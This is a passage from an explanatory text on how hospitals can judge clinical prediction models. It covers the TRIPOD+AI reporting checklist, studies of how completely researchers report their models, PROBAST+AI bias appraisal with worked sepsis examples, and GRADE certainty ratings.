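A hospital can learn from a development record only if the developers publish it or hand it over. In the earlier invented example, 90% of sound models and 20% of flawed ones passed a well-run external test, so a pass raised the hospital's confidence that its model was sound from 50% to 82%. Suppose the researchers don't report whether some of the test patients were also in the training data. If some were, the test was too easy, and perhaps 90% of flawed models would have passed it. A hospital that thinks half of such tests have this fault should expect 55% of flawed models to pass, so a pass raises its confidence only to 62%, even if the researchers did keep the test patients out of the training data.

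Medical researchers try to prevent such gaps with reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a study must state. The main one for prediction models is TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis).

### From TRIPOD to TRIPOD+AI

The first TRIPOD checklist appeared in 2015 and has 22 items, divided into 37 parts. It was written mainly for regression models, which a paper can print as a formula. Most machine-learning models have no simple formula, and the TRIPOD+AI statement notes that readers sometimes cannot even tell which predictors such a model uses. Off-the-shelf software had also made models much quicker to build, and researchers published at least 731 prediction studies on covid-19 in the first year of the pandemic.

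TRIPOD+AI replaced the old checklist in April 2024. It has 27 items with 52 parts and applies to both regression and machine learning. Collins and colleagues put 65 candidate items to a panel that included statisticians, clinicians, journal editors and regulators. The panel rated them in two online rounds, with 170 people in the first and 200 in the second. An item normally advanced if at least 70% rated it desirable or essential. An item on patient and public involvement in the research got 69% in the second round, but the organisers kept it for discussion at the final meeting, and it is now item 19. The organisers also drew on reviews of published studies. Still, the choice of items rests on what experts agreed readers need, and nobody measured which omissions most often conceal a bad model.

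Many of the new requirements concern fairness. Authors must now describe known health inequalities, how well their data represent the intended patients, and how the model performs in important subgroups. Collins and colleagues explain that a model may do worse for people who are missing from its data, and that a test on data that also lack those people will not reveal the problem. A new section on open science covers the study's protocol, registration, data and code, which outsiders need to check the results.

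TRIPOD+AI is for studies that build a model or test its predictions. Other guidelines apply to other stages and other kinds of system.

| Guideline | Published | Studies it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Building a prediction model or evaluating its performance |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Diagnostic accuracy: comparing an AI test's results with a reference standard |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early use with patients, including safety and how staff work with the system |
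| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Clinical trials of care that includes an AI system |
| TRIPOD-LLM | 2025 | Large language models in healthcare |

Collins and colleagues did not consider language models when they wrote TRIPOD+AI, though they think many of its principles also apply to these models. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, now lists TRIPOD-LLM as a specialised version of TRIPOD+AI.

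A hospital considering a sepsis model can learn how well it predicts from a vendor report that fully follows TRIPOD+AI. For evidence that patients benefit, the hospital should look for a trial report that follows CONSORT-AI.

### What a missing item can hide

TRIPOD+AI requires authors to state where their data came from, what dates it covers and which patients were eligible. Without the source, a doctor can't tell whether the model was trained on trial volunteers, a university hospital's sickest patients or patients like hers. Missing dates can hide the fact that a model is out of date. A covid-19 model built on patients from March 2020, for example, reflects the disease before there were vaccines. Missing eligibility criteria can hide the fact that a test was too easy, because researchers who leave out every patient with an uncertain diagnosis are left with clear-cut cases, which almost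 any model will rank well.

Authors must also define the outcome because, as the sepsis example showed, the definition can change a model's AUROC. They must describe any steps they took to keep the people assessing the outcome from seeing the predictors. A doctor who has seen a raised lactate may be more likely to record sepsis, in which case lactate predicts a label that it influenced. For each predictor, authors must say how and when staff measured it, because readers cannot detect leakage without this information. They must also report the treatments patients received, which were the source of the asthma rule in the pneumonia study.

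If authors do not justify their sample size, readers may not notice that a model was developed on too few patients for its number of predictors and is probably overfitted. They also may not notice that a validation study was too small to show that a model predicts poorly.

If a study doesn't report how it handled missing data, readers may not realize that the model was developed on an unrepresentative group of patients. Doctors tend to order lactate tests for patients who worry them. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 patients on a ward had the test, and 45 of them developed sepsis, compared with 7 of the other 700. If the developers delete every patient without a lactate result, the model learns from a group in which 15% have sepsis, although the rate on the ward is 5.2%. It will then probably overestimate the risk for most patients, which readers could anticipate if the study reported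 that incomplete records were deleted.

Authors should explain how they divided their data between building the model and testing it. Collins and colleagues define the two parts as having no patients in common. But if researchers divide a dataset by admission, a patient admitted more than once can easily end up in both parts, and a flexible model may then do well partly by recognising that patient. If the two parts come from different places, authors must also list how these differ in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. Without that list, readers may not be able to tell whether an "external validation" was done at a sister hospital with the same staff and software.

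Every performance estimate needs a confidence interval. An AUROC of 0.85 from 200 patients, 20 of whom had sepsis, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.96. The same AUROC from 20,000 patients, 2,000 of whom had sepsis, has an interval of 0.84 to 0.86. A brochure that gives only "0.85" makes the two results look the same. Studies should also report results for subgroups, because an average can be misleading, as it was for the invented skin-cancer model.

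A hospital that wants to run its own test needs the model itself. Authors must give enough detail for others to calculate predictions for new patients, through a formula, code or an online service, and must disclose any restrictions on access. The analysis code, which is a separate reporting item, can reveal mistakes that the authors didn't notice and so wouldn't describe in the text, such as choosing the predictors before setting the test patients aside.

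None of the checklist's 52 parts calls for post-hoc explanations of individual outputs, or for evidence that such explanations are faithful to the model. Researchers can therefore publish heat maps without testing them and still comply fully. The checklist is about how well models predict, so this omission is not an expert judgment against explanations. However, a hospital that can run the model can produce and test explanations itself, while explanations alone would not let it reconstruct the model.

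An omission does not prove that the researchers made the corresponding mistake. They may have cut a paragraph to meet a word limit, although Collins and colleagues allow details to be moved to supplementary material. The hospital can ask them. If they don't answer, it should treat the question as open and give the performance figures less weight.

### How much published studies leave out

Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, examined 53 studies that each built a model and validated it internally and externally. They scored the 31 studies of conventional models against TRIPOD and the 22 machine-learning studies against TRIPOD+AI, and counted an item as met only if the study reported every applicable part of it. On average, the studies met 34% of the items, with 38% for conventional models and 28%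 for machine learning. The table gives the share of studies that met some of the items discussed above.

| What the authors should report | Conventional models (TRIPOD) | Machine learning (TRIPOD+AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | 90% | 23% |
| Dates | 32% | 14% |
| Eligibility criteria | 42% | 64% |
| Definition of the outcome | 29% | 36% |
| Definition of the predictors | 6% | 9% |
| Justification of the sample size | 0% | 0% |
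| Handling of missing data | 35% | 9% |
| Full model | 13% | 5% |
| Performance, with intervals | 16% | 0% |

Much of the gap in reporting scores between machine-learning and conventional studies comes from using two checklists, although the review's title suggests that machine-learning researchers describe their work less well. TRIPOD+AI's item on data sources also requires researchers to justify their choice and discuss how representative the data are. Its item on interpreting results adds fairness, which probably explains why 97% of the conventional studies met that item and none of the machine-learning studies did. On a rough calculation from the published scores, leaving out these two items cuts the gap from about 10 percentage points to between 5 and 6. The studies date from 2020 to 2023, so none could have followed TRIPOD+AI, which was published in 2024. Partheniadis and colleagues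 themselves advise caution about the overall comparison.

The low scores in both columns are harder to explain away. Most of these studies did not fully report their dates, even though Covid-19 changed quickly. Few gave enough detail for a hospital to run the model on its own patients.

Reporting was also poor before the pandemic. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022) assessed 152 studies from all medical specialties, published in 2018 and 2019, against the original TRIPOD. The median study met 39% of the items. Only about 5% of the studies gave the full model, and 6% reported its performance completely. Andaur Navarro and colleagues conclude that readers rarely get the information they need to decide whether to use a model.

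External validation is the evidence a hospital would most like to see, but it is also poorly reported. Whittle, Legha and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement*, found 287 cancer prediction studies from June and July 2023, eight years after TRIPOD. Of these, 89 included an external validation, usually of a model that the same researchers had just built. Only three of the 287 tested an existing model without building a new one. Among the 89 validations, one included a sample size calculation, 58% gave confidence intervals and 64% assessed calibration. Three-quarters did not explain how the researchers had calculated predictions for the new patients. An average over several hospitals is of limited use to a doctor at one of them, but in the 31 studies whose validation data came in clusters, such as several hospitals, none of the researchers examined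 whether performance varied between centres or subgroups.

### Why the percentages vary so much

Other recent reviews report much higher figures. Salama, Godinich and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, found that 28 cancer studies scored about 60% on TRIPOD+AI on average. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*, found a median of 65% in 30 studies of oesophageal cancer. *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury* reports a median of 74%, and *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reports an overall rate of 79%.

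Reporting scores depend heavily on how reviewers score each item, so they don't show that heart researchers describe their models twice as fully as covid-19 researchers. None of the 53 covid-19 studies met the item on abstracts, while all 28 of Salama and colleagues' studies did, as did all seven in *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk*. The abstracts themselves could hardly differ so completely. The item is a list of details, 12 of them in the 2015 version according to *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases*, and a strict reviewer gives credit only if all are there. If authors included each detail 90% of the time, independently of the others, a strict reviewer would pass only 28% of the abstracts, while one who counted details would give an average score of 90%.

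The checklists differ as well. The spinal-injury and aortic reviews used the 2015 version of TRIPOD, which has no separate items for fairness or health inequalities. Yan and colleagues used their own modified version of TRIPOD+AI. Reviewers also choose different studies to score and disagree about what counts as "not applicable". *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, does not combine two adherence figures from its field, for reasons like these.

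*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard scoring tool to make future adherence figures comparable. The tool divides the guideline into 136 elements, some with automatic scoring rules, and has separate versions for studies that build a model, test one or do both. If reviewers adopt it, they will at least be able to tell whether reporting improves over time.

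Even a standard score would be a poor guide for a hospital, because it gives every item the same weight. In the aortic reviews, which had a score of 79%, nearly all studies met items such as the title, the study dates and the discussion of limitations. Only 27.5% gave the full model, 32.5% described the treatments patients had received, and 17.5% justified their sample size, though these are among the items a hospital needs most. A hospital would do better to ignore the total and look up the few items that could change its decision.

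### Checklists and box-ticking

Publishing a checklist seems to change little by itself. *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) compared prediction studies from before and after 2015 in seven leading general medical journals. Some aspects of reporting had improved, but many were still poor.

The evidence on TRIPOD+AI is still early. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) checked four items in 522 abstracts about AI models in orthopaedics, from the 18 months before the guideline and the 18 months after.

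| Item in the abstract | Before (214 abstracts) | After (308 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| Names the performance measures | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Gives the numbers of patients and outcomes | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Gives confidence intervals | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Gives a study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

No abstract in either period met all four items, and none of the changes was statistically significant. At most four of the 522 abstracts could have met every item, because only four mentioned a registration. Many studies in the second period had also finished before the guideline came out, and the full papers may contain what the abstracts lack. The figure for confidence intervals is more worrying than the absence of fully compliant abstracts, because an interval takes up only a few characters and most statistical software can produce one.

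Some critics expect little from checklists even when authors use them, because authors may fill them in only to satisfy a journal. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) cites research finding that many authors regarded STROBE, a similar checklist for observational studies, as an administrative chore. That attitude can make their claims of compliance inaccurate. In the covid-19 review, for example, 16 of the 53 studies stated that they followed TRIPOD, but by the reviewers' strict scoring none of the 53 fully met the items on the abstract and the sample size, so all 16 claims were at least partly false.

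*Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* covers 140 studies. Only one included a completed checklist, and that study met 52% of the items, below the median of 57%. The six studies that cited TRIPOD had a median of 64%. A single study is weak evidence about whether completing the checklist improves reporting, but it does show that a completed checklist does not guarantee a complete report.

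Defenders of checklists can reply that what authors disclose matters more than their attitude. If authors grudgingly disclose that they deleted 700 incomplete records, readers still learn about the deletion. Collins and colleagues also recommend that authors give the page or line where each item appears, so an editor can check a tick in seconds. A false tick is then a sign that nobody checked, which journals can fix. Singh cites research on other guidelines in which compulsory checklists and enforcement by editors improved reporting more than publishing the guideline alone.

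Few journals have gone that far with TRIPOD. *Increased endorsement of TRIPOD and other reporting guidelines* (Heus, Idema and colleagues, 2024) found that about three-quarters of high-impact medical journals endorsed some reporting guidelines, but only 20% endorsed TRIPOD. *European Radiology* advised authors to consult TRIPOD but did not require it, and only four of the journal's 96 studies in the radiology review cited it. The disappointing figures are therefore mostly evidence about voluntary checklists, and much weaker evidence about what an enforced one would achieve.

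The reply is weaker when researchers do the research itself as a formality. Whittle and colleagues suspect that some treat external validation as a procedural step, without saying what they wanted to find out or whether the result was good enough for any purpose. An editor can make these researchers describe their test in full, but a full description doesn't make the test demanding.

### Complete reports of bad studies

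Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality. Authors can fully satisfy several of its items by reporting that they prepared no protocol, did not register the study and involved no patients.

Suppose a team builds a sepsis model from 150 admissions, 12 of them with sepsis. It tries 40 predictors, deletes incomplete records, takes some inputs from discharge codes, tests the model on the patients used to build it and reports an AUROC of 0.97. The model is probably worthless, but the study could score close to 100% on the checklist if the team describes all this accurately and fills in the remaining items. A second team might do everything well but score 65% because it forgot to mention its funding, its dates and several other details.

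Some reviewers nevertheless use the score as a measure of quality. Yan and colleagues rated the methodological rigour of the 30 studies they reviewed by the share of checklist items each one met, and counted anything over 66.7% as high. By that standard, only the first team's study would be highly rigorous.

The first team's report is still useful, because a reader who knows about the 12 cases and the discharge codes can reject the model without testing it. But she has to know that 12 cases are too few for 40 predictors, and that information is not in TRIPOD+AI. Reviewers use a separate tool, PROBAST+AI, to judge the reported methods.

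## Whether judging a model's development predicts its performance

Critical appraisal means reading a study to decide whether its methods justify its conclusions. Doctors often learn it from lists of questions, such as the *Clinical Prediction Rule Checklist* (2018) from CASP, a British training programme. CASP based its core checklists on readers' guides in the medical journal *JAMA*. It designed them for teaching in workshops and does not suggest adding up the answers. Researchers who have to compare dozens of models need firmer rules, and since 2019 many have used PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool).

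A PROBAST rating is useful to a hospital only if poorly rated models tend to perform worse than expected on new patients. Researchers have checked this for models of heart disease and brain injury.

### Judging the model and judging the test

The 2019 version of PROBAST had 20 questions. In *PROBAST+AI*, Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) replaced them with 34 that apply to both regression and machine learning. They chose the questions much as the organisers of TRIPOD+AI chose reporting items, by surveying experts in three rounds and normally requiring at least 80% support for each question.

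Sixteen questions are about how developers made the model, and 18 are about how researchers tested it. Moons and colleagues separate the two because developers make a model once but any number of teams can test it, and because mistakes at each stage have different consequences. Careless development tends to produce a model that predicts poorly, while careless testing makes a model's measured performance too high or too low, whether the model is good or bad. Moons and colleagues therefore speak of the *quality* of a model's development and the *risk of bias* in its evaluation.

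Both parts cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The first three domains have 11 questions in total, which are the same in both parts. Analysis has five questions about development and seven about evaluation. Reviewers answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no" or "no", or note that the study doesn't say. "Yes" is always the good answer. They then rate each domain as low, high or unclear, where "high" means high concern about quality or high risk of bias.

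A "no" does not automatically mean that the whole domain is rated high. For example, if the staff who recorded the outcome could see each patient's lactate result, that matters a great deal when the outcome is sepsis, because diagnosing sepsis is partly a judgement, but hardly at all when the outcome is death.

Reviewers judge applicability separately, for every domain except analysis, by asking whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the reader's intended use. A well-made model can therefore be applicable in one hospital but not in another.

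### An appraisal of an invented sepsis model

Suppose a university hospital builds a model that uses readings from a patient's first day to predict sepsis over the following two days. The team has data on 1,200 admissions, 60 of them with sepsis. It considers 30 predictors, keeps eight, and reports an AUROC of 0.88 after bootstrapping. The table applies some of the PROBAST+AI questions, slightly reworded, to this model.

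| Domain | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Did the exclusions leave a representative group? | Yes. The team excluded only children and patients who already had sepsis on the first day. |
| Predictors | Were the predictors available when staff would use the model? | Yes. They all come from first-day vital signs and blood tests. |
| Predictors | Did staff measure them in a similar way for everyone? | Probably yes. All the wards use the same laboratory and charts. |
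| Outcome | Did the assessors decide who had sepsis without seeing the predictors? | Yes. Two specialists read the later records with the first-day readings hidden. |
| Analysis, development | Was the sample size reasonable? | No. There are only two sepsis cases for each predictor considered. |
| Analysis, development | Did the team handle missing data properly? | Probably no. It gave every patient without a lactate result the average value. |
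| Analysis, evaluation | Did the bootstrapping repeat every step of model-building? | No. The team chose the eight predictors once, using all the patients, and repeated only the final fitting. |
| Analysis, evaluation | Did the team measure performance properly, including calibration? | No. It reported only the AUROC. |

A reviewer would rate the risk of bias low in the first three domains and high in analysis, which makes the overall rating high for both development and evaluation. One high rating is enough because good work in the other domains, such as careful diagnosis of sepsis by specialists, can't correct the published figure. With 30 candidates and 60 cases, some of the eight predictors were probably selected by chance. The bootstrapping could not reveal this because it left out the selection step, so the 0.88 is probably too high.

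Moons and colleagues allow exceptions to this rule. For example, reviewers can change an overall rating from "high" to "low" when the main complaint is that nobody has tested the model externally, provided the developers had a large dataset and validated the model properly within it.

Applicability depends on which hospital is considering the model. The model may suit the university hospital's own wards, but a small regional hospital that measures lactate only in emergencies should rate its concern about applicability as high, because it would often lack one of the model's inputs.

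Suppose another hospital tests the finished model on 20,000 of its own patients, 800 of whom develop sepsis. It runs the study well and finds an AUROC of 0.74. Reviewers answer only the 18 evaluation questions for this study and rate its risk of bias as low. The concern about the model's development remains, but the hospital can now believe the 0.74. Moons and colleagues explicitly allow for this combination of ratings. A poor rating for development therefore matters most when nobody has yet tested the model well.

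Real appraisals often look like this invented one. *Diagnostic models for sepsis-associated encephalopathy* reviews ten models for a brain disorder that sepsis can cause. The reviewers rated all ten at high risk of bias for analysis, but only two for participants, two for predictors and three for outcome. The two rated high for predictors needed measurements that are hard to get in routine care. Among the three rated high for outcome, the reviewers found inconsistent definitions and subjective judgements by clinical staff.

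### What happened to 556 heart-disease models

Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, compared models' risk-of-bias ratings with their later performance. They used a registry of 1,382 cardiovascular disease models published from 1990 to early 2015. Researchers had externally validated 556 of them at least once.

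The full 2019 tool took up to an hour per model and needed expert reviewers. Venema and colleagues therefore picked six of its questions, which a trained assistant could answer in about 15 minutes. The six cover how the developers

- assessed the outcome
- matched the number of predictors to the number of cases
- handled continuous measurements such as age
- dealt with missing data
- chose predictors (testing each one on its own counts as a fault)
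- corrected for overfitting.

A model was rated high risk if it had any one of the faults, but the last two faults were ignored for models with a very large number of cases per predictor. Two reviewers also rated 102 of the models with the full tool, without knowing how the models had performed in validation. Of the 98 models rated high risk with the full tool, 96 were also rated high risk with the six questions, as were none of the four rated low risk.

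Of the 556 models, 527 came out as high risk, 20 as low and nine as unclear. For 1,147 validations, Venema and colleagues could compare the AUROC in the new patients with the one the developers had published. They measured the change as a share of the model's advantage over chance:

% change = 100 × [ (validation AUROC − 0.5) − (development AUROC − 0.5) ] / (development AUROC − 0.5)

A model with an AUROC of 0.80 has an advantage of 0.30 over chance. If it scores 0.77 in new patients, it has lost a tenth of that advantage, a change of −10%. The table gives the results and converts them for a model that started at 0.80.

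| Rating of development | Validations | Median change (middle half of results) | AUROC for a model that started at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 28 | −0.9% (−6.2% to +4.2%) | 0.797 (0.781 to 0.813) |
| High risk | 1,113 | −11.7% (−33.3% to +2.6%) | 0.765 (0.700 to 0.808) |

The typical gap is about 0.03 in AUROC. After Venema and colleagues adjusted for differences between the models and between the validations, the estimated gap was 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 27.6). For a model that started at an AUROC of 0.80, this is a gap of about 0.05, and anything from 0.02 to 0.08 is plausible.

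Two other factors had effects of similar size. Models lost about 8 points more when the new patients differed clearly from the original ones, for instance in the inclusion criteria or the length of follow-up. They also lost about 1.2 points for each year between development and validation, or 12 points over a decade. A hospital can check both factors without appraising the methods.

The evidence about low-risk models is thin, because they account for only 28 of the 1,147 validations. The results for low-risk and high-risk models also overlap widely. High-risk models did better than their developers had reported in more than a quarter of their validations, and they held up better than the typical low-risk model between a quarter and a half of the time. Some high-risk models lost more than 100% of their advantage over chance, and so ranked new patients worse than chance would.

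Another weakness is that 60% of the models in the registry had no external validation. If researchers prefer to validate models that look promising, the unvalidated ones may be worse. Venema and colleagues also had to leave out calibration, because studies reported it too rarely and in too many ways. They suspect that faults in development affect calibration more than discrimination. If so, the study misses some of the harm done by bad methods.

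### Inflated figures or worse models?

A fall in AUROC can mean that a model does badly in new patients or that its published AUROC was too high. Several of the six questions are about overfitting, which inflates the published AUROC. The ratings could therefore predict the size of the fall without predicting which models perform better in new patients.

The brain-injury study suggests that this happens. In *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022) examined 18 models of recovery after moderate or severe brain injury, which researchers had validated 245 times in total. They rated the models with the 2019 version of PROBAST and used the same measure of change.

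| Rating of development | Validations | Median AUROC in development | Median AUROC in validation | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 139 | 0.78 | 0.80 | +8% |
| Unclear | 61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0% |
| High risk | 45 | 0.86 | 0.79 | −18% |

The high-risk models looked much better than the low-risk ones when their developers published them, but the two groups of models ranked new patients about equally well. The rating was a good guide to whether a model's published AUROC would hold up in new patients, but a poor guide to which models were better. Retel Helmrich and colleagues conclude that poor methods lead to worse performance in new patients, but the median AUROCs in their table hardly support this for discrimination. However, the medians come from different groups of patients, so comparing the models on the same patients could still show a difference.

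This study's 245 validations are also not fully independent of one another. A single family of models, IMPACT, accounts for 127 of the 139 validations in the low-risk group, so the result may reflect something particular to IMPACT. Ewout Steyerberg helped to develop both sets of low-risk models and is an author of this study and the one on heart disease, although he did not rate the brain-injury models.

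The AUROC depends on the patients as well as the model. Participants in a trial tend to resemble one another, which makes them harder to rank. Models built on ordinary patients and tested on trial participants lost about 18 points more than models built and tested on patients from the same type of study. A hospital could easily mistake such a drop for a fault in the model.

The ratings are most useful when a hospital has only the developers' own performance figure. Suppose one vendor advertises an AUROC of 0.86 for a model rated high-risk, and another advertises 0.82 for a model rated low-risk. If each model's AUROC changes by the median amount for its rating in the heart-disease study, both will score about 0.82 in new patients. But if good external validations exist for both models, the hospital should compare those results instead.

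Both studies tested the 2019 tool, mostly on regression models. We can only infer whether the ratings work as well for neural networks, or with the new questions in PROBAST+AI. Small samples may inflate the published performance of flexible models even more than that of regression models. But some of the new questions are about faults that a fall in AUROC would not reveal.

One question in PROBAST+AI is whether developers who corrected for class imbalance, where far fewer patients have the outcome than do not, recalibrated the model afterwards. Suppose 5% of patients develop sepsis, and the developers copy the sepsis cases until they make up half the training data. The ratio of cases to non-cases goes from 1:19 to 1:1, so the model learns odds that are 19 times too high and predicts a 50% risk for a patient whose true risk is 5%. The order of the patients hardly changes, so the AUROC looks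 fine in both development and validation. A test of whether the answer to this question predicts performance would therefore have to measure calibration.

### Whether reviewers agree

A rating can predict performance only if it depends mainly on the study and not on who reads it. Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

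κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Venema and colleagues' two reviewers gave the same overall rating to 90% of the 102 models, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.33. Both rated nearly every model at high risk of bias, so they would have agreed on about 85% of the models by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85), or 0.33. Low kappas for PROBAST are therefore partly due to how few models pass.

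Agreement between separate reviews is lower. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023) collected PROBAST ratings from 139 reviews and found kappas from 0.04 to 0.26 for the four domains. For individual questions, kappas ranged from −0.14, which is worse than chance, to 0.49.

The lopsided ratings can't explain all of this. Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, used Gwet's AC₁, a statistic that lopsided ratings distort less. Six raters who had never used PROBAST read its published guidance and independently assessed 20 studies of melanoma risk. Their agreement on the overall rating was 0.07, barely above chance. The group then discussed its disagreements in two four-hour meetings and wrote a manual with rules for melanoma studies. On the next 22 studies, agreement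 rose to about 0.48. The improvement was clear for the outcome and analysis domains but negligible for participants and predictors.

Recent reviews report much better agreement. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used PROBAST+AI and reported a kappa of 0.86 for the overall rating, but only 0.32 for the lowest-scoring domain. *Risk prediction models for cognitive impairment in patients with cerebral small vessel disease* reported a kappa of 0.78 between two reviewers using the older tool. In both cases, however, the two raters belonged to the same team. Kaiser and colleagues point out that raters who work together develop a shared standard, which may differ from another team's.

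Differences in standards may explain some surprising results. *The Effectiveness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Predicting Healthcare Service Quality Metrics* rated 33 of 46 studies as low risk. Those studies may have been better than studies in other fields, but other teams pass only a few per cent of models, so it is more likely that these reviewers were also more lenient. A hospital comparing two models should therefore have the same people rate both.

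### When nearly every model fails

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, reviewed 185 studies that tested models that predict death from a severe liver condition. They made 1,417 assessments, one for each combination of model, patient group and time point, and rated 1,410 as high risk and seven as low.

Song and colleagues applied the 2019 tool strictly, so a single "no" was enough to rate a whole domain at high risk of bias. In 1,273 of the assessments, the researchers had not reported calibration. This is a serious omission, but the AUROC may still be accurate. Song and colleagues also marked tests down for having fewer than 100 deaths. A small test gives an imprecise AUROC, and Moons and colleagues warn against confusing imprecision with bias, although their list of questions about bias includes one on sample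 size. A "high" rating can therefore mean that a figure is wrong, that it is imprecise, or that a different figure is missing.

Models do not pass much more easily under PROBAST+AI. Sun and colleagues used it to assess the development of 98 machine-learning models for infections after surgery, and rated 91 as high concern, seven as unclear and none as low. For evaluation, they rated 95 of 97 as high risk. The common faults were unsuitable or unclear study designs, too little data for the complexity of the model, no method for dealing with missing data, and no check of calibration.

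Sun and colleagues included only "explainable" models, so all 98 came with some account of which inputs mattered most. Some were simple enough to read directly, and for many of the others the developers used SHAP. A hospital therefore cannot take an explanation as a sign that the developers did the rest of their work well. The review had no comparison group, so it does not show whether models without explanations are better or worse made.

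A model with a bad rating may still perform well. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* rated 64 studies at high risk of bias for development and 50 for evaluation. It also combined the external validations from 18 studies and found a respectable AUROC of 0.79, although the results varied widely and some of the validations may be biased.

The likelihood ratio measures how weak the evidence from a "high" risk rating is. Here, a heart-disease model *held up* in a validation if it lost no more than 6.2% of its advantage over chance. By the published quartiles, low-risk models held up in three-quarters of their validations. For high-risk models, the quartiles suggest about 40%, assuming that the results are spread evenly between them.

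| Rating | Held up | Did not hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 21 | 7 |
| High risk | about 445 | about 668 |

The model had a low-risk rating in 4.5% of the validations where it held up and 1.0% of those where it did not, a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. A hospital that was 50% sure a model would hold up should become about 81% sure after learning of a low-risk rating. This evidence is nearly as strong as that from the invented external test earlier, but it rests on 28 validations, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower.

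Models were rated high risk in 95.5% of the validations in which their performance held up and in 99.0% of those in which it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.96, so a high-risk rating should lower the hospital's confidence that a model's performance will hold up from 50% to 49%. The rating adds almost no information because almost every model gets it. It would be even less informative for the liver models, where 99.5% of the assessments were high risk.

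Venema and colleagues suggest adding an intermediate rating. The high-risk models in their study differed greatly in how many faults they had, and those with fewer faults generally lost less of their advantage. But counting faults treats them all alike, as does the rule that one fault is enough to make a model high-risk. Venema and colleagues note that PROBAST gives a dangerously small dataset the same weight as a missing performance measure.

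A hospital can learn more from the individual answers than from the overall rating. If the developers of a sepsis model did not report calibration, the hospital can measure it on last year's patients. If they had only two cases per predictor, the hospital should expect the published AUROC to fall. If they took some inputs from discharge codes, the published AUROC is weak evidence of how the model would perform on the wards.

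## Grading the whole body of evidence on a model

A hospital may find several studies of a model, with different results and different faults. PROBAST+AI helps it judge each study, but the hospital still has to decide what the studies show together. Medical researchers do this with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which a working group has been developing since 2000. More than 100 organisations use it, according to Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues in *GRADE Guidelines 30*. Raters state a claim, such as "this drug prevents strokes", collect all the relevant studies, and grade how certain they can be that the claim is true.

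### Four levels and five reasons

*Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognosis* (Iorio, Spencer and colleagues, 2015) defines GRADE's four levels of certainty for estimates of how often something will happen to a group of patients. At high certainty, raters are very confident that the true risk is close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, they think it is probably close but could be substantially different. At low certainty, they think it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, they think it probably is.

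Raters start at one of these levels and can lower the rating for five reasons. A serious problem usually lowers it by one level and a very serious one by two. The examples in the table come from Iorio and colleagues.

| Reason | What raters ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did flaws in the studies distort their results? | Some studies of repeat strokes did not count those in the first three or four weeks. |
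| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree by enough to matter? | Estimates of bleeding on blood thinners ranged from 0.65 to 7.53 cases per 100 patients a year. |
| Indirectness | Do the patients and outcomes match the question? | Studies of suicide in people with eating disorders mostly covered patients with further problems, such as drug addiction. |
| Imprecision | Is the confidence interval too wide to settle the decision? | A cancer risk of 6.3 to 16.4 per 1,000 a year straddled a cut-off of 10 for close follow-up. |
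| Publication bias | Are studies with other results likely to be missing? | Small studies of a condition that can lead to cancer of the gullet found much more cancer than large ones. |

For claims about treatments, randomised trials start at high certainty and observational studies start at low. Doctors choose whom to treat, so treated patients may differ from untreated ones in ways that affect their outcomes, and random assignment removes most of this problem. Questions about prognosis don't compare treatments, so Iorio and colleagues start at high certainty for observational studies that follow patients over time.

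People grading the evidence on a prediction model usually trust observational studies more than trials, because trials exclude many ordinary patients. In research on blood thinners, small and medium-sized trials typically found 1.80 bleeds per 100 patients a year, compared with 2.68 in large observational studies and 3.09 in large trials with broader entry rules.

The same reasoning applies to a test of a sepsis model's accuracy, which compares predictions with what happened and needs no control group. It does not apply to the claim that patients do better when staff use the model, because that is a claim about a treatment. A comparison of death rates before and after a hospital switched the model on would therefore start at low certainty.

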